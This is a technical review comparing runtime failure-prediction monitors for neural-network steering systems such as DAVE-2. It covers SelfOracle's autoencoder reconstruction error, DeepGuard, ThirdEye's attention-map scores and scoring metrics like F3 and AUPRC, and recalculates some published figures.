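# Runtime safety monitors for self-driving software: how self-assessment oracles, ensembles and other uncertainty estimates compare

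## What a driving monitor does and how its alarms are scored

A runtime monitor scores a driving system's reliability while the system runs and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. The idea is older than machine learning. Engineers of dependable systems write down a safety rule, measure the state of the machine and its surroundings, and check the rule while the machine operates. This approach works poorly for cars that steer by neural network, and *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons. For a task such as reading a road from a camera image, engineers have no straightforward alternative to a neural network that could serve as an independent check, and a safety engineer can learn very little from a rule about the values of individual neurons. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based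 Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) still lists writing formal rules over a network's learned representations as an open challenge.

Researchers have therefore built monitors that learn from data what ordinary driving looks like, or what happens in the lead-up to a failure. These monitors use quite different signals, and experiments comparing them have produced conflicting results. A 2022 study and a 2024 study that share recordings rank the same two monitors in opposite order.

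### The driving network

Most of the experiments monitor one small network, NVIDIA's DAVE-2, which takes an image from a front-facing camera and returns a steering command. An early predecessor, ALVINN, showed in 1989 that a trained network could steer a car on public roads. A later project, DAVE, steered a radio-controlled car through a junk-filled alley and crashed about every 20 metres in complex surroundings. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020), a history of the work, reports that the team saw "great technical risk" in moving the approach to real cars.

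*End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) explains how the team trained DAVE-2. People drove for about 72 hours with three cameras behind the windshield while a computer logged their steering. The network has nine layers and about 250,000 parameters. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the squared difference between the network's steering command and the human's. Recordings of competent driving rarely show how to recover from a mistake, so the team added shifted and rotated views of the road and paired each with a steering command that would bring the car back into position in two seconds.

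NVIDIA judged the result by counting interventions. In simulation, an intervention occurred whenever the car strayed more than a metre from the lane centre. Each one counted as six seconds of human driving, the team's estimate of the time a person needs to retake control, re-centre the car and restart the self-steering. Ten interventions in 600 seconds therefore gave 90% autonomy. On a typical road drive in New Jersey, the car steered itself about 98% of the time.

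Researchers who study monitors usually retrain DAVE-2 in a driving simulator from the online school Udacity, where the car circles a closed track at up to 30 miles per hour. The task is mainly lane keeping. *ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) describes the network as a function from an image to a steering angle between −25° (full left) and +25° (full right). DAVE-2 has no map and no memory of earlier frames. Many other driving systems divide the work among modules for perception, prediction, planning and control. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) noted that single-network and modular designs coexist and neither had clearly prevailed.

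### Why a wrong angle is not a failure

*Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Weiss and colleagues, 2020) explains why a monitor cannot simply predict wrong steering angles. Nobody knows the best angle for a situation the car has not met before, and even with a reference angle, nobody can say in advance how many degrees of difference make an error. For example, a driver who takes a bend slightly wide and then corrects has not failed.

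Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, measured how well steering error predicts driving failure by testing three steering networks offline and online on 90 simulated scenarios. In the offline test, the network received a fixed sequence of images and passed if its average steering error stayed under 2.5°. In the online test, the network steered the car and passed if the car stayed within about a metre of the lane centre. The two results disagreed in 45.5%, 63.3% and 60.0% of the scenarios, depending on the network. In 150 of the 152 disagreements, the network passed offline but strayed too far online. In one scenario, the error stayed below 1° on every frame, yet the car ended up more than 1.5 metres from the lane centre because small errors accumulated. The percentages compare averages over whole drives, so they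 don't establish how well the error on a single frame predicts failure, though the 1° case suggests that it predicts poorly. *Mind the Gap!* (2021), which compares virtual with physical testing of self-driving cars, also treats mean squared error as a poor guide to how a network performs on the road.

A module can also make errors without causing the whole system to fail. *MoDitector* (2025), a study of how to test multi-module driving systems, reports an experiment that added random noise to the outputs of the perception, prediction and planning modules. Unless the noise was extreme, errors in a module alone did not effectively lead to system failures.

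The monitors in these experiments therefore predict misbehaviour, meaning a failure of the whole vehicle. Stocco, Weiss and colleagues count collisions and departures from the road. They leave out jerky steering and harsh braking, which also break the requirements for a good ride but rarely hurt anyone. A simulator can detect collisions and road departures automatically, then put the car back on the track so that one recording contains many failures.

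### From camera frame to alarm

Nearly every monitor takes a signal, such as the camera image, the steering output or something inside the network, and turns it into a number that should be high when driving is likely to go wrong. SelfOracle, for instance, uses the difference between the camera image and a copy made by an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then redraws it.

Scores vary from frame to frame, and one unusual frame rarely affects how the car moves, so most monitors smooth the scores. Some take the mean of the last few frames. Others split the drive into short windows and keep the maximum score in each, which barely smooths the scores because one high frame sets the score for the whole window. The monitor raises an alarm if the result exceeds a threshold. Researchers often set the threshold so that only a small share of scores from safe driving, say 5%, would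 exceed it.

After an alarm, the system can hand control to a person, slow down, or stop somewhere safe, depending on the car. All of these take time, so an alarm that comes too late is useless. Grewal and colleagues treat three seconds' warning as enough at 30 miles per hour, based on earlier work in the same simulator. The car covers about 40 metres in that time. This may well be enough for automatic braking, but it looks short for a person who has stopped paying attention. NVIDIA allowed six seconds for a person to take over the car and correct its course, though that takes longer than just avoiding the verge.

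The main simulator experiments mostly leave out this last stage. They use replay evaluation, in which researchers record the drives and then score the monitor on the recordings. This lets researchers compare several monitors on identical drives, but it cannot show whether an alarm would have prevented a crash, because alarms cannot change a recorded drive.

### What a monitor can see and what it learns from

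Monitors differ in how much access to the driving system they need. A black-box monitor uses only the driving network's inputs and outputs. A data-box monitor also needs the network's training images, to learn what familiar input looks like. A white-box monitor uses the network's internal activations or gradients, or runs a modified version of the network. The literature uses these labels loosely. Grewal and colleagues point out that several monitors usually called black-box, including SelfOracle, depend on the training data and are therefore data-box methods. Access also matters commercially, because a company that buys a driving system from a supplier may never see its weights or training set.

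Dario and colleagues instead classify monitors by what they are supposed to detect. Some monitors check that the car is within the operating conditions its designers intended, such as a certain range of weather. Others look for inputs unlike the training data. A third group tries to detect inputs on which the particular network being monitored will go wrong, whether or not they look unusual. Much of the literature treats the last two as the same, but it shouldn't. Dario and colleagues call unfamiliarity at best a rough proxy for error. A network may drive well through a light fog it has never met, then fail on a sunny bend similar to those in its training data.

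A self-assessment oracle trains without failure labels. It uses only data from nominal conditions, which are the conditions in the training data under which the system drives safely. The argument for this approach is that nobody can collect a representative sample of failures in advance, and that developers who had one would use it to train a better driving system. A counterargument is that the monitor learns to recognise only normal conditions, not failures. Monitors trained on labelled failures learn to predict failures directly, but they can still perform poorly. In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), which compares trained classifiers as monitors of a perception component, two standard kinds improved safety no more than a random monitor did in one of the tests.

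Access and labels affect which failures a monitor can catch. SOTIF, a safety standard that covers hazards from a system's functional shortcomings, distinguishes external anomalies from internal ones. An external anomaly is an unfamiliar condition outside the network, such as snow on a road that appeared only in sunshine in the training data. An internal anomaly is a fault in the network itself, such as one caused by mislabelled training data. Researchers create internal anomalies by training mutants, which are copies of the driving network with a deliberate fault, and letting them drive in good weather. A monitor that checks only images can't easily detect that a mutant is about to miss a sunny bend, because the images look normal until the car is already leaving the road.

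Statisticians draw another distinction, between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge. For example, if a network's training data contained no snow, training it on snowy roads would help. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the data themselves. Two people steer the same bend a little differently, and recording more drives won't remove that variation. Grewal and colleagues link external anomalies to epistemic uncertainty, which is the kind a monitor most needs to detect. A score that mixes the two may rise on a stretch of road where several steering angles would be safe.

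### Counting alarms

To score a monitor, researchers divide the recordings into frames, windows of a few seconds or whole drives, and label each unit as a failure or as safe. A failure unit is usually one shortly before a misbehaviour. The detection window is the time before the failure in which an alarm counts as a correct prediction. Grewal and colleagues test windows from one to three seconds before the car leaves the road, and they discard the frames after that point because an alarm there comes too late to predict the failure.

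An alarm in a failure unit is a true positive (TP) and an alarm in a safe unit is a false positive (FP), or false alarm. Silence in a failure unit is a false negative (FN), or missed failure, and silence in a safe unit is a true negative (TN). Three ratios follow:

- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of failures that the monitor catches.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of alarms that are right.
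- False positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of safe units that set off an alarm.

Even a low false positive rate can produce many false alarms. If a monitor gives one verdict every three seconds, a rate of 5% means about 60 false alarms in an hour of uneventful driving.

Precision also depends on how common failures are in the test. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) gives an example with 20 cases. A classifier with 60% recall and a 40% false positive rate has a precision of 0.60 when ten of the cases are positive. With five positives, the same rates give a precision of 0.33. *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves* (Williams, 2020) studies this dependence in general. If r is the ratio of failure units to safe units, then precision = r × recall / (r × recall + false positive rate). Changing the mix of recordings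 can therefore raise or lower a monitor's precision even if its recall and false positive rate stay the same.

All three ratios apply to a single threshold. To compare monitors across every threshold, researchers use the area under the ROC curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate. This area, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen failure unit scores above a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC does not depend on the base rate, which is the share of units that are failures. That makes it convenient for comparing data sets, but when failures are rare, a monitor can have a respectable AUROC and very poor precision. Stocco and colleagues therefore also report the area under the precision-recall curve, AUPRC, in their 2020 experiment.

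The F-score condenses precision P and recall R at a single threshold:

F-beta = (1 + beta²)PR / (beta²P + R)

With beta = 1, precision and recall count equally. Safety studies of driving monitors often choose beta = 3, which gives F3 = 10PR / (9P + R), or 10TP / (10TP + 9FN + FP) in counts, so a missed failure weighs as much in the denominator as nine false alarms. Stocco and colleagues justify this choice in the ThirdEye study on the grounds that a missed failure can lead to a crash, while a false alarm annoys the driver. That reasoning holds only while false alarms are few enough for the car to keep driving itself. In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, some classifiers raised so many that the perception component's output would have been useless to the driving functions. As Flach and Kull point out in *Precision-Recall-Gain Curves*, the F-score and AUPRC can also rank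 two monitors differently, because AUPRC takes an arithmetic mean of precision, while the F-score uses a harmonic mean.

The always-alarm monitor, which raises an alarm on every unit, can still get a fairly high F3 score. Suppose a recording has 100 windows and 20 of them precede a failure, a base rate of 20%. The monitor catches all 20 failures and raises 80 false alarms, so its recall is 1 and its precision is 0.20, the same as the base rate. Its F1 is 0.4 / 1.2, or 0.33, while its F3 is 2 / 2.8, or 0.71.

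| Base rate | Precision | F1 | F3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.91 |

A monitor that most engineers would prefer to a constant alarm catches 14 of the 20 failures in the same 100 windows and raises 8 false alarms. Its F1 is 0.67, twice that of the constant alarm, but its F3 is only 0.69, slightly below the constant alarm's. An F3 of 0.7 or even 0.9 therefore means little without the base rate of failures.

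A monitor that always alarms scores less well on the threshold-free measures. It gives every unit the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5. Its AUPRC equals the base rate, which Saito and Rehmsmeier show is also what a random classifier gets. An AUPRC of 0.30 is therefore six times the base rate on recordings where 5% of the windows precede a failure, but no better than constant alarm if 30% do.

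## SelfOracle: judging the road by how well an autoencoder redraws it

SelfOracle is the self-assessment oracle from the 2020 experiment by Stocco and colleagues. Later studies, including Grewal and colleagues', use it as a baseline for newer monitors. It uses only images from the car's centre camera. An autoencoder trained on ordinary sunny driving copies each image, and SelfOracle raises an alarm when the copies become poor. A poor copy suggests an unfamiliar scene. SelfOracle makes a much bigger assumption when it treats unfamiliar scenes as dangerous.

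### From image to score

The autoencoder compresses each image into a short list of numbers, called the code, and redraws the image from it. Training makes the copies as close to the originals as possible. The code is far smaller than the image, so it cannot hold every pixel. The network has to rely on features that the training images share, such as the shape of the road and the colour of the sky, so it copies an image badly when those features are missing.

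The reconstruction error is the mean squared difference between the image x and its copy x':

d(x, x') = (1 / WHC) × Σ (x[c][i,j] − x'[c][i,j])²

Here W and H are the image's width and height in pixels, C is the number of colour channels, and the sum covers every pixel in every channel.

Stocco and colleagues built four autoencoders that copy one image at a time. The simple autoencoder has a single hidden layer, and the deep one has five fully connected layers. The convolutional autoencoder uses the filters common in image recognition, which preserve where things are in the picture. The variational autoencoder learns a probability distribution over codes, which helps give similar scenes similar codes. The team also built an LSTM, a network with a memory of earlier inputs, which predicts the current frame from only the frames before it.

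SelfOracle averages the error over the last k frames before comparing it with a threshold. If a flash of glare raises the error to 0.10 in one frame after nine frames at 0.038, the ten-frame average is only 0.044. Results barely changed as k varied between 4 and 15.

In a technical report on the same work, Stocco and colleagues plot the reconstruction error while DAVE-2 drives four laps. A frame from a sunny lap had an error of 0.0137, well below the threshold of 0.025. In light rain, the car strayed from the centre but stayed on the road, and the error reached 0.0267, slightly above the threshold. In heavy rain at night, the error reached 0.0588 and the car drove off the road.

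### Setting the threshold

An engineer chooses an acceptable false alarm rate, ε, and sets the threshold at the reconstruction error that only a share ε of nominal frames exceeds. Finding that threshold by counting frames is unreliable when ε is small, because few nominal frames have large errors. Stocco and colleagues collected 124,638 training images, so a rate of one in 10,000 would depend on about 12 frames. At 10 to 13 frames a second, those could all come from one second on one bend. Any threshold above the largest error in the data has an estimated false alarm rate of zero, because no frame exceeds it.

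SelfOracle instead fits a Gamma distribution to the nominal errors and reads the threshold off its tail. The Gamma distribution is a skewed curve for positive quantities, with density

f(x) = β^α x^(α−1) e^(−βx) / Γ(α)

The shape α controls how lopsided the curve is, the rate β controls its scale, and Γ(α) is a constant that makes the total area 1. The mean is α/β.

Stocco and colleagues chose this curve because the sum of the squares of normally distributed errors approximately follows a Gamma distribution. The match is exact only if the pixel errors are independent and equally variable, which they aren't. In the team's published fit, α is 15, the value that 30 independent pixel errors would give, but the driving networks' input images contain 39,600 pixel values. Errors across large parts of the image are evidently correlated. A better reason to use the Gamma curve is that it closely fits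 the histogram of errors.

The fit uses maximum likelihood, which picks the α and β that make the observed errors most probable. For any α, the best β is α divided by the mean error. (The 2020 paper prints the inverse of this, but its fitted values only make sense this way round.) A computer then searches for the α that satisfies

ln α − ψ(α) = ln(mean error) − mean of ln(error)

where ψ is the derivative of ln Γ.

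For example, ten made-up nominal errors of 0.026, 0.029, 0.031, 0.034, 0.036, 0.038, 0.041, 0.044, 0.049 and 0.055 have a mean of 0.0383. The logarithm of the mean is −3.262 and the mean of the logarithms is −3.287, so the right-hand side is 0.025. This gives an α of about 20.1 and a β of 20.1 / 0.0383, or about 525. The threshold is the point with a share ε of the curve's area to its right. It is 0.053 for a false alarm rate of 5% and 0.061 for 1%. None of the ten errors exceeds 0.056, so the estimated false alarm rate for a threshold there is zero by counting, but about 3% from the fitted curve.

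The published fit, for a variational autoencoder on DAVE-2's nominal images, has α = 15 and β = 392. This gives a mean error of 0.038 and thresholds of 0.056 for a 5% rate, 0.065 for 1% and 0.076 for 0.1%. The smaller the chosen rate, the more the threshold depends on the shape of the fitted curve where there is almost no data.

### 72 simulated drives

Stocco and colleagues collected training images by driving ten laps on each of three tracks in the Udacity simulator (Lake, Jungle and Mountain). They used the images to train the autoencoders and three steering networks: DAVE-2, a similar small network called Epoch, and Chauffeur, which also uses features from the previous 100 frames. They wanted the networks to drive several laps in sunshine without failing.

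Each network then drove two laps of each track in eight conditions, for a total of 72 simulations. The conditions were the original sunshine, a day/night cycle, rain, fog, snow, and the day/night cycle combined with each type of weather. The weather strengthened and weakened over a 60-second loop, with rain ranging from 100 to 10,000 particles a second. The simulations produced 778,592 images and 765 collisions or road departures.

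The team compared SelfOracle with an earlier image check from *DeepRoad*, by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues. *DeepRoad* mainly tested driving networks on computer-generated snow and rain, but it also proposed a way to reject unsuitable images while the car drives. The check passes each image through VGGNet, a network trained to recognise everyday objects, and extracts features describing the image's content and texture. It compresses these to three numbers, then measures the average distance to the 100 nearest images in a sample of 600 from the training set. With a threshold of 2.5, the check rejected all of the rainy images, 85% of the snowy ones and 21% of the sunny ones. The rain and snow came from YouTube videos, while the sunny and training images came from a Udacity dataset, so the cameras and roads differed as well as the weather. This probably made the images easier to separate.

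Stocco and colleagues had no access to DeepRoad's code, so they wrote their own version and enlarged the sample to 3,000 images. Their version took about 45 milliseconds per image, compared with 3 for the autoencoders. Its running time grows with the number of training images, whereas an autoencoder's does not.

To score the monitors, the team cut the recordings into windows of 30 frames, or about three seconds. A failure window ended 50 frames, a little over four seconds, before a crash or road departure. An alarm in those last 50 frames counted for nothing, because the car would need that time to react. The team also ignored the 60 frames after each failure, while the car got going again. These are the combined results for the three steering networks, with thresholds set for a 5% false alarm rate:

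| Monitor | Recall | Precision | False positive rate, altered conditions | False positive rate, sunshine | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 77.0% | 28.3% | 11.9% | 4.6% | 0.924 | 0.320 |
| Simple autoencoder | 72.4% | 29.8% | 10.6% | 5.2% | 0.907 | 0.312 |
| Deep autoencoder | 55.9% | 30.2% | 6.1% | 4.5% | 0.911 | 0.301 |
| LSTM | 9.8% | 31.5% | 0.7% | 0% | 0.915 | 0.329 |
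| Convolutional autoencoder | 3.6% | 19.4% | 0.5% | 2.2% | 0.864 | 0.255 |
| DeepRoad | 32.7% | 12.1% | 9.7% | 5.4% | 0.799 | 0.159 |

The variational autoencoder caught more than twice as many failures as DeepRoad, with a slightly higher false positive rate. The simple autoencoder, which has a single hidden layer, did nearly as well. The LSTM had the best AUPRC in the table but caught fewer than one failure in ten. Its scores ranked the windows well, but its threshold was much too high, as its lack of false alarms in sunshine suggests. AUROC and AUPRC do not measure how well the threshold is placed.

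In sunshine, the false alarm rates of the variational, simple and deep autoencoders came close to the 5% target, which supports the Gamma fit. When the target was lowered to 1%, the variational autoencoder's actual rate was 0.2%, but its recall fell to 56%. At one verdict every three seconds, the lower target reduces its false alarms from about 55 an hour to two or three. Many engineers would accept the lower recall, since few drivers would put up with a false alarm every minute.

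### What the 77% counts

The paper's headline claim, that SelfOracle can predict 77% of misbehaviours up to six seconds in advance, combines two separate results. The 77% is the variational autoencoder's recall on windows that end just over four seconds before the failure. The six seconds come from a graph of AUPRC, which declined gently as the team moved the windows further from the failure. Stocco and colleagues did not expect such a gentle decline, and they warn that their simulations may partly explain it, because the injected weather changed slowly and the images were already strange long before the car left the road. The six-second figure therefore depends as much on how fast the simulated rain built up as on SelfOracle, and a sudden hazard would give less warning.

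The 77% means that the variational autoencoder caught 405 of 526 failure windows, although the drives contained 765 failures. The labelling rules exclude a failure that comes too soon after another, which probably accounts for most of the difference. The technical report reports the 77% with a 1% false alarm rate in nominal conditions, but the results table gives 4.6% at that setting.

The false positive rate of 11.9% in altered conditions is harder to interpret because Stocco and colleagues counted only the first of any consecutive false alarms. They reasoned that the first would already have triggered a response from the car. The published counts suggest that this rule removed many windows. The convolutional autoencoder never raised an alarm at the stricter threshold, so the rule removed none of its 16,242 safe windows. The variational autoencoder's results at the 5% setting cover only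 8,649. If the missing 7,593 were all repeated false alarms, as the rule implies, the variational autoencoder raised false alarms in about 53% of the safe windows in altered conditions.

The rule also favors a monitor that sounds its alarm continuously from the start of the rain until the crash, because it counts this as one false alarm and one correct prediction. A monitor that always sounded its alarm would get at most one false alarm for each unbroken stretch of safe driving. With 765 failures and 63 drives in altered conditions, there can be no more than 828 such stretches. Its precision would therefore be at least 39%, compared with 28% for the variational autoencoder. Its recall and false positive rate would both be 100%, and only the false positive rate would show that the monitor was useless.

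### DeepGuard

*DeepGuard* (Hussain, Ali and Hong, 2021) uses much the same design in the same simulator, with autoencoders and a Gamma threshold, but also uses the alarms to control the car. A reconstruction error just above the threshold of 0.05 triggers a lane departure warning if it persists. From 0.059 the car slows down, and from 0.069 it brakes to a stop and hands control to a person. With a variational autoencoder, DeepGuard caught 80% of failures with Epoch, 84% with DAVE-2 and 94% with Chauffeur, at false positive rates between 10% and 15%. Its responses prevented 87% to 89% of the failures it predicted. Braking effectively keeps the car on the road, so the main drawback is false alarms, each of which can slow or stop a car that was driving safely.

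Hussain and colleagues conclude that DeepGuard outperforms SelfOracle. However, their figures for SelfOracle are identical to those in the 2020 paper, including the individual counts, while DeepGuard's come from new drives with different numbers of failures. DeepGuard's higher recall may therefore reflect easier recordings.

### When a poor copy does not mean danger

Reconstruction error gives every pixel the same weight, but a steering network depends heavily on a few of them. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, the usual error is 0.038 and the alarm threshold is 0.056. If a lane marking that covers 1% of the image has worn away and the autoencoder draws it anyway, those pixels are wrong by 0.5. This adds 0.01 × 0.5², or 0.0025, and the total of about 0.041 raises no alarm. If the marking is intact but clouds darken half the image by 0.2, and the autoencoder draws the usual bright sky,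 the error grows by 0.5 × 0.2², or 0.02. The total of 0.058 raises an alarm, even though the clouds are less likely than the missing marking to send the car off the road.

Stocco and colleagues blame this sort of harmless novelty for the extra false alarms in altered conditions. Much of the injected rain and fog was too light to cause a failure but still made the images harder for the autoencoder to reconstruct.

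The same image also gets the same score whichever network is steering, even though some networks handle bad weather better than others. By the published counts, failures followed about 1.4% of the windows when Chauffeur drove, compared with 4.4% for DAVE-2 and 5.3% for Epoch. Because Chauffeur failed less often in the same range of weather, a larger share of the variational autoencoder's alarms were false. Its precision was 20% with Chauffeur, 33% with DAVE-2 and 32% with Epoch.

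SelfOracle can miss a faulty driving network on a familiar road. Reconstruction error compares only the image and its copy, so a steering fault cannot change the score until it changes the view. The 2020 experiment could not reveal this weakness because it measured recall only on drives with altered weather or light. In their later ThirdEye study, Stocco and colleagues added mutated driving networks to the test.

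An autoencoder can also miss a dangerous scene because it copies the scene too well. In *Confidence-driven Weighted Retraining for Predicting Safety-Critical Failures in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Stocco and Tonella link this to the size of the autoencoder's code. A large code may hold enough detail to reproduce heavy rain that was absent from the training images, which keeps the error low. If the code is too small, the autoencoder may be unable to reproduce even ordinary scenes, which increases false alarms. The variational autoencoder of 2020 had a code of two numbers, which Stocco and Tonella later judged too small for the variety in the training images.

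### Retraining on false alarms

Conditions change after a monitor goes into service, and some ordinary scenes are rare in its training data from the start. To address both problems, Stocco and Tonella (2021) keep training the autoencoder on images from the road. This needs no labels, because the correct output for each image is the image itself. Retraining the steering network on the same images would require someone to supply the right steering angles.

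To decide which images are safe to learn from, Stocco and Tonella use a second signal that reflects how well the car is driving, and they test two candidates. One is the car's distance from the centre of the road, with a limit of 1.5 metres on two tracks and 0.5 metres on the narrow Jungle track. The other is Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the steering network 128 times on the same image, randomly disabling different units each time. If the steering angles vary widely, the network is uncertain. When the reconstruction error is above its threshold but the second signal is normal, the method treats the alarm as probably false and saves the image for retraining.

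During retraining, each image is weighted by its reconstruction error. An image with an error of 0.09 contributes nine times as much to the weighted total as one with an error of 0.03, because both its weight and its error are three times as large. This pushes the autoencoder to improve on the scenes it copies worst. An earlier version of the method duplicated the poorly copied images and discarded many of the good ones. It removed fewer false alarms and did more damage to the copies of scenes the autoencoder had previously handled well.

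Stocco and Tonella tested the method on DAVE-2, with one steering network and one autoencoder per track. In sunshine, their preferred variational autoencoder, with a code of 16 numbers, averaged 149 probable false alarms per track before retraining. Weighted retraining reduced this to 11 when dropout selected the images and to 3 when distance from the road centre did. In rain, recall for failures three seconds ahead rose from 73% to 91% with either signal, and precision rose from 70% to 90%. Recall could easily have fallen instead, because an autoencoder that learns to copy more scenes may become less sensitive to dangerous ones. Performance fell for predictions more than four seconds ahead, which is another reason for caution about the six-second headline figure from 2020.

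False alarms fell in the same sunny weather and on the same tracks as the original training, so the drop shows that retraining can fill gaps in what the autoencoder learned about familiar roads. It is weaker evidence that a monitor can adapt to a real change in conditions, such as the arrival of autumn. Rain was the only unfamiliar condition tested, though Stocco and Tonella expect similar results for snow and fog.

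Retraining also makes the monitor depend on the quality of the second signal. If a car stays in its lane through thick fog, the method may save those images as harmless, and the retrained autoencoder will then be slower to raise an alarm in fog. Stocco and Tonella did not observe this in their experiments, but they list it as an open problem. The retrained score still depends only on the image, so it cannot reveal a faulty steering network on a sunny road. Dropout does reflect the state of the steering network, and Stocco and Tonella suggest that it might serve as a monitor on its own, though running the network 128 times per frame takes a lot of computing power.

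## ThirdEye: using the network's attention maps as a warning signal

SelfOracle gives a camera frame the same score whether a good network or a broken one is steering. In 2022, Stocco and colleagues tried to fix this with ThirdEye, a white-box monitor that measures how the steering network responds to each image.

### From image to attention map

An attention map records how strongly each pixel affects a network's output. Despite the name, it has nothing to do with the attention layers of language models, and DAVE-2 has no such layers. If f(x) is the steering angle for an image x, the map is the derivative of that angle with respect to every pixel:

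h(x) = ∂f(x) / ∂x

For example, if brightening one pixel of a lane marking by 0.01 changes the steering angle by 0.02°, the pixel's value in the map is 2. A pixel of sky that doesn't affect the angle has a value of 0.

Raw maps look speckled. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suggest that this is because the derivatives can jump about even when the image changes too little for a person to notice. Their remedy adds random noise to n copies of the image, computes a map for each copy and averages the maps:

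ĥ(x) = (1/n) × Σ h(x + noise)

ThirdEye uses 20 copies and a noise level of 20%. Smilkov and colleagues found that noise of 10% to 20% worked well and that adding copies beyond about 50 made little visible difference, so 20 copies may leave some speckle.

In one example of ordinary driving, the attention map has two clusters of high values along the edges of the lane. In an example from a few seconds before a failure, many of the high values are in the background.

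### Turning maps into scores

The simplest of ThirdEye's three scores is the average value of the attention map. Stocco and colleagues expected attention to become weaker and more scattered when the network was driving badly, which would lower the average. But ThirdEye raises an alarm when a score goes above its threshold, so a falling average should miss these failures. In the experiments, the average caught most of them, so it must have risen before many failures, contrary to the stated explanation.

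Another score measures how much the map changes from one frame to the next, on the assumption that constantly shifting attention indicates low confidence. The published formula subtracts the previous map from the current one, pixel by pixel, and averages the differences. As written, it gives only the change in the map's average. Suppose a four-pixel map goes from 0.8, 0.2, 0, 0 to 0, 0, 0.2, 0.8. Attention has moved across the image, but the differences cancel and the score is 0. Averaging the absolute differences would give 0.5. The paper describes its scores as strictly positive, which an average of signed differences need not be, so the software may well use absolute values.

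The last score is the reconstruction error of a variational autoencoder that ThirdEye trains on attention maps from nominal driving. SelfOracle also uses reconstruction error, but computes it on camera images. A familiar road can therefore get a high score in ThirdEye if the network's attention map for it is unusual.

ThirdEye groups the scores into short windows and takes either the maximum or the mean of each. It sets the threshold the same way SelfOracle does, with a target false alarm rate of 5%.

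### The weather and mutant recordings

The team tested ThirdEye on 71 one-lap drives in the Udacity simulator. Two later comparisons reuse these recordings.

In 51 of the drives, a healthy DAVE-2 network drove through bad weather or changing light. Of these, 21 came from the 2020 SelfOracle experiment and are the extreme conditions, because the light changes severely as well as the weather. The other 30 are milder, with normal daylight and only rain, fog or snow added, each at ten intensities from 10% to 100%.

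Mutants, which are networks with deliberately inserted faults, drove the remaining 20 laps in sunshine. The team took them from the published materials for DeepCrime, a tool that inserts a fault into a network's training data or code and then trains the network with it. In *DeepCrime*, Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella (2021) derived 35 kinds of fault from earlier studies of real bugs and implemented 24 of them. Those studies drew on programming forums, code repositories and interviews. One of the implemented faults mislabels training data. Steering angles have no natural classes, so DeepCrime sorts them into three groups, divided at one standard deviation either side of zero, and gives some examples in one group a label from another.

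*ASE 2022*, a copy of the ThirdEye study's code page, lists 18 mutants. Eight have a different activation function, the rule that turns a unit's input into its output. Four have a different dropout rate, three have an added penalty on large weights, two have mislabelled training data and one has a different measure of training error.

These faults are fairly realistic. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2025) compared mutants with real bugs from four public datasets. Mutants made before training, as DeepCrime's are, behaved more like the real bugs than mutants made by altering a trained network. But each DeepCrime mutant has only one fault, while real faulty networks often have several.

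The simulator marks every frame as on or off the track. For each failure, the team tested a one-second detection window placed one, two and three seconds before the car left the road, and ignored the off-track frames. Grewal and colleagues point out that the windows were always 15 frames long, but different computers had recorded the drives at different frame rates, so a window covered more time in some recordings than in others.

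Stocco and colleagues counted 349 failures, while Grewal and colleagues later counted 265 in the same recordings. Mutants caused 66% of the 349, or about 230, which is 11 or 12 failures a lap. Stocco's team had already discarded mutants that failed consistently from the start, but a developer would still notice a car that failed this often long before release. The drives are therefore weak evidence about subtler faults.

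### How well the scores predicted failures

Each cell gives precision (%), recall (%) and F3 as published, averaged over the three warning times:

| Monitor | Extreme conditions | Milder weather | Mutants | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Maximum of each window** | | | | |
| ThirdEye, map average | 39 / 90 / 0.81 | 44 / 78 / 0.72 | 82 / 100 / 0.98 | 55 / 89 / 0.83 |
| ThirdEye, map change | 30 / 100 / 0.80 | 34 / 96 / 0.80 | 69 / 100 / 0.96 | 44 / 99 / 0.85 |
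| ThirdEye, map reconstruction | 27 / 89 / 0.79 | 34 / 98 / 0.82 | 69 / 100 / 0.96 | 44 / 96 / 0.85 |
| SelfOracle | 23 / 87 / 0.33 | 23 / 98 / 0.69 | 48 / 74 / 0.69 | 31 / 86 / 0.57 |
| **Mean of each window** | | | | |
| ThirdEye, map average | 32 / 59 / 0.52 | 19 / 31 / 0.29 | 67 / 58 / 0.59 | 39 / 50 / 0.47 |
| ThirdEye, map change | 21 / 64 / 0.57 | 25 / 53 / 0.47 | 70 / 82 / 0.80 | 38 / 67 / 0.61 |
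| ThirdEye, map reconstruction | 15 / 38 / 0.35 | 25 / 76 / 0.62 | 51 / 65 / 0.63 | 30 / 60 / 0.53 |
| SelfOracle | 17 / 71 / 0.33 | 21 / 88 / 0.62 | 16 / 24 / 0.22 | 18 / 61 / 0.39 |

SelfOracle's F3 of 0.33 in extreme conditions looks like a mistake, because a precision of 23% and a recall of 87% give an F3 of 0.68. Averaging over uneven drives could explain a small gap, but hardly one this large. The error affects the paper's claim that ThirdEye improved F3 by 142% in extreme conditions and by 49% overall. Recalculating every F3 from the published precision and recall still puts the map-change score ahead of SelfOracle in all three groups of recordings, but reduces the gains to about 19% in extreme conditions and 22% overall. Prazeres (2023), in *ADS Testing with Attention*, a master's thesis by one of ThirdEye's creators, repeats the original figures.

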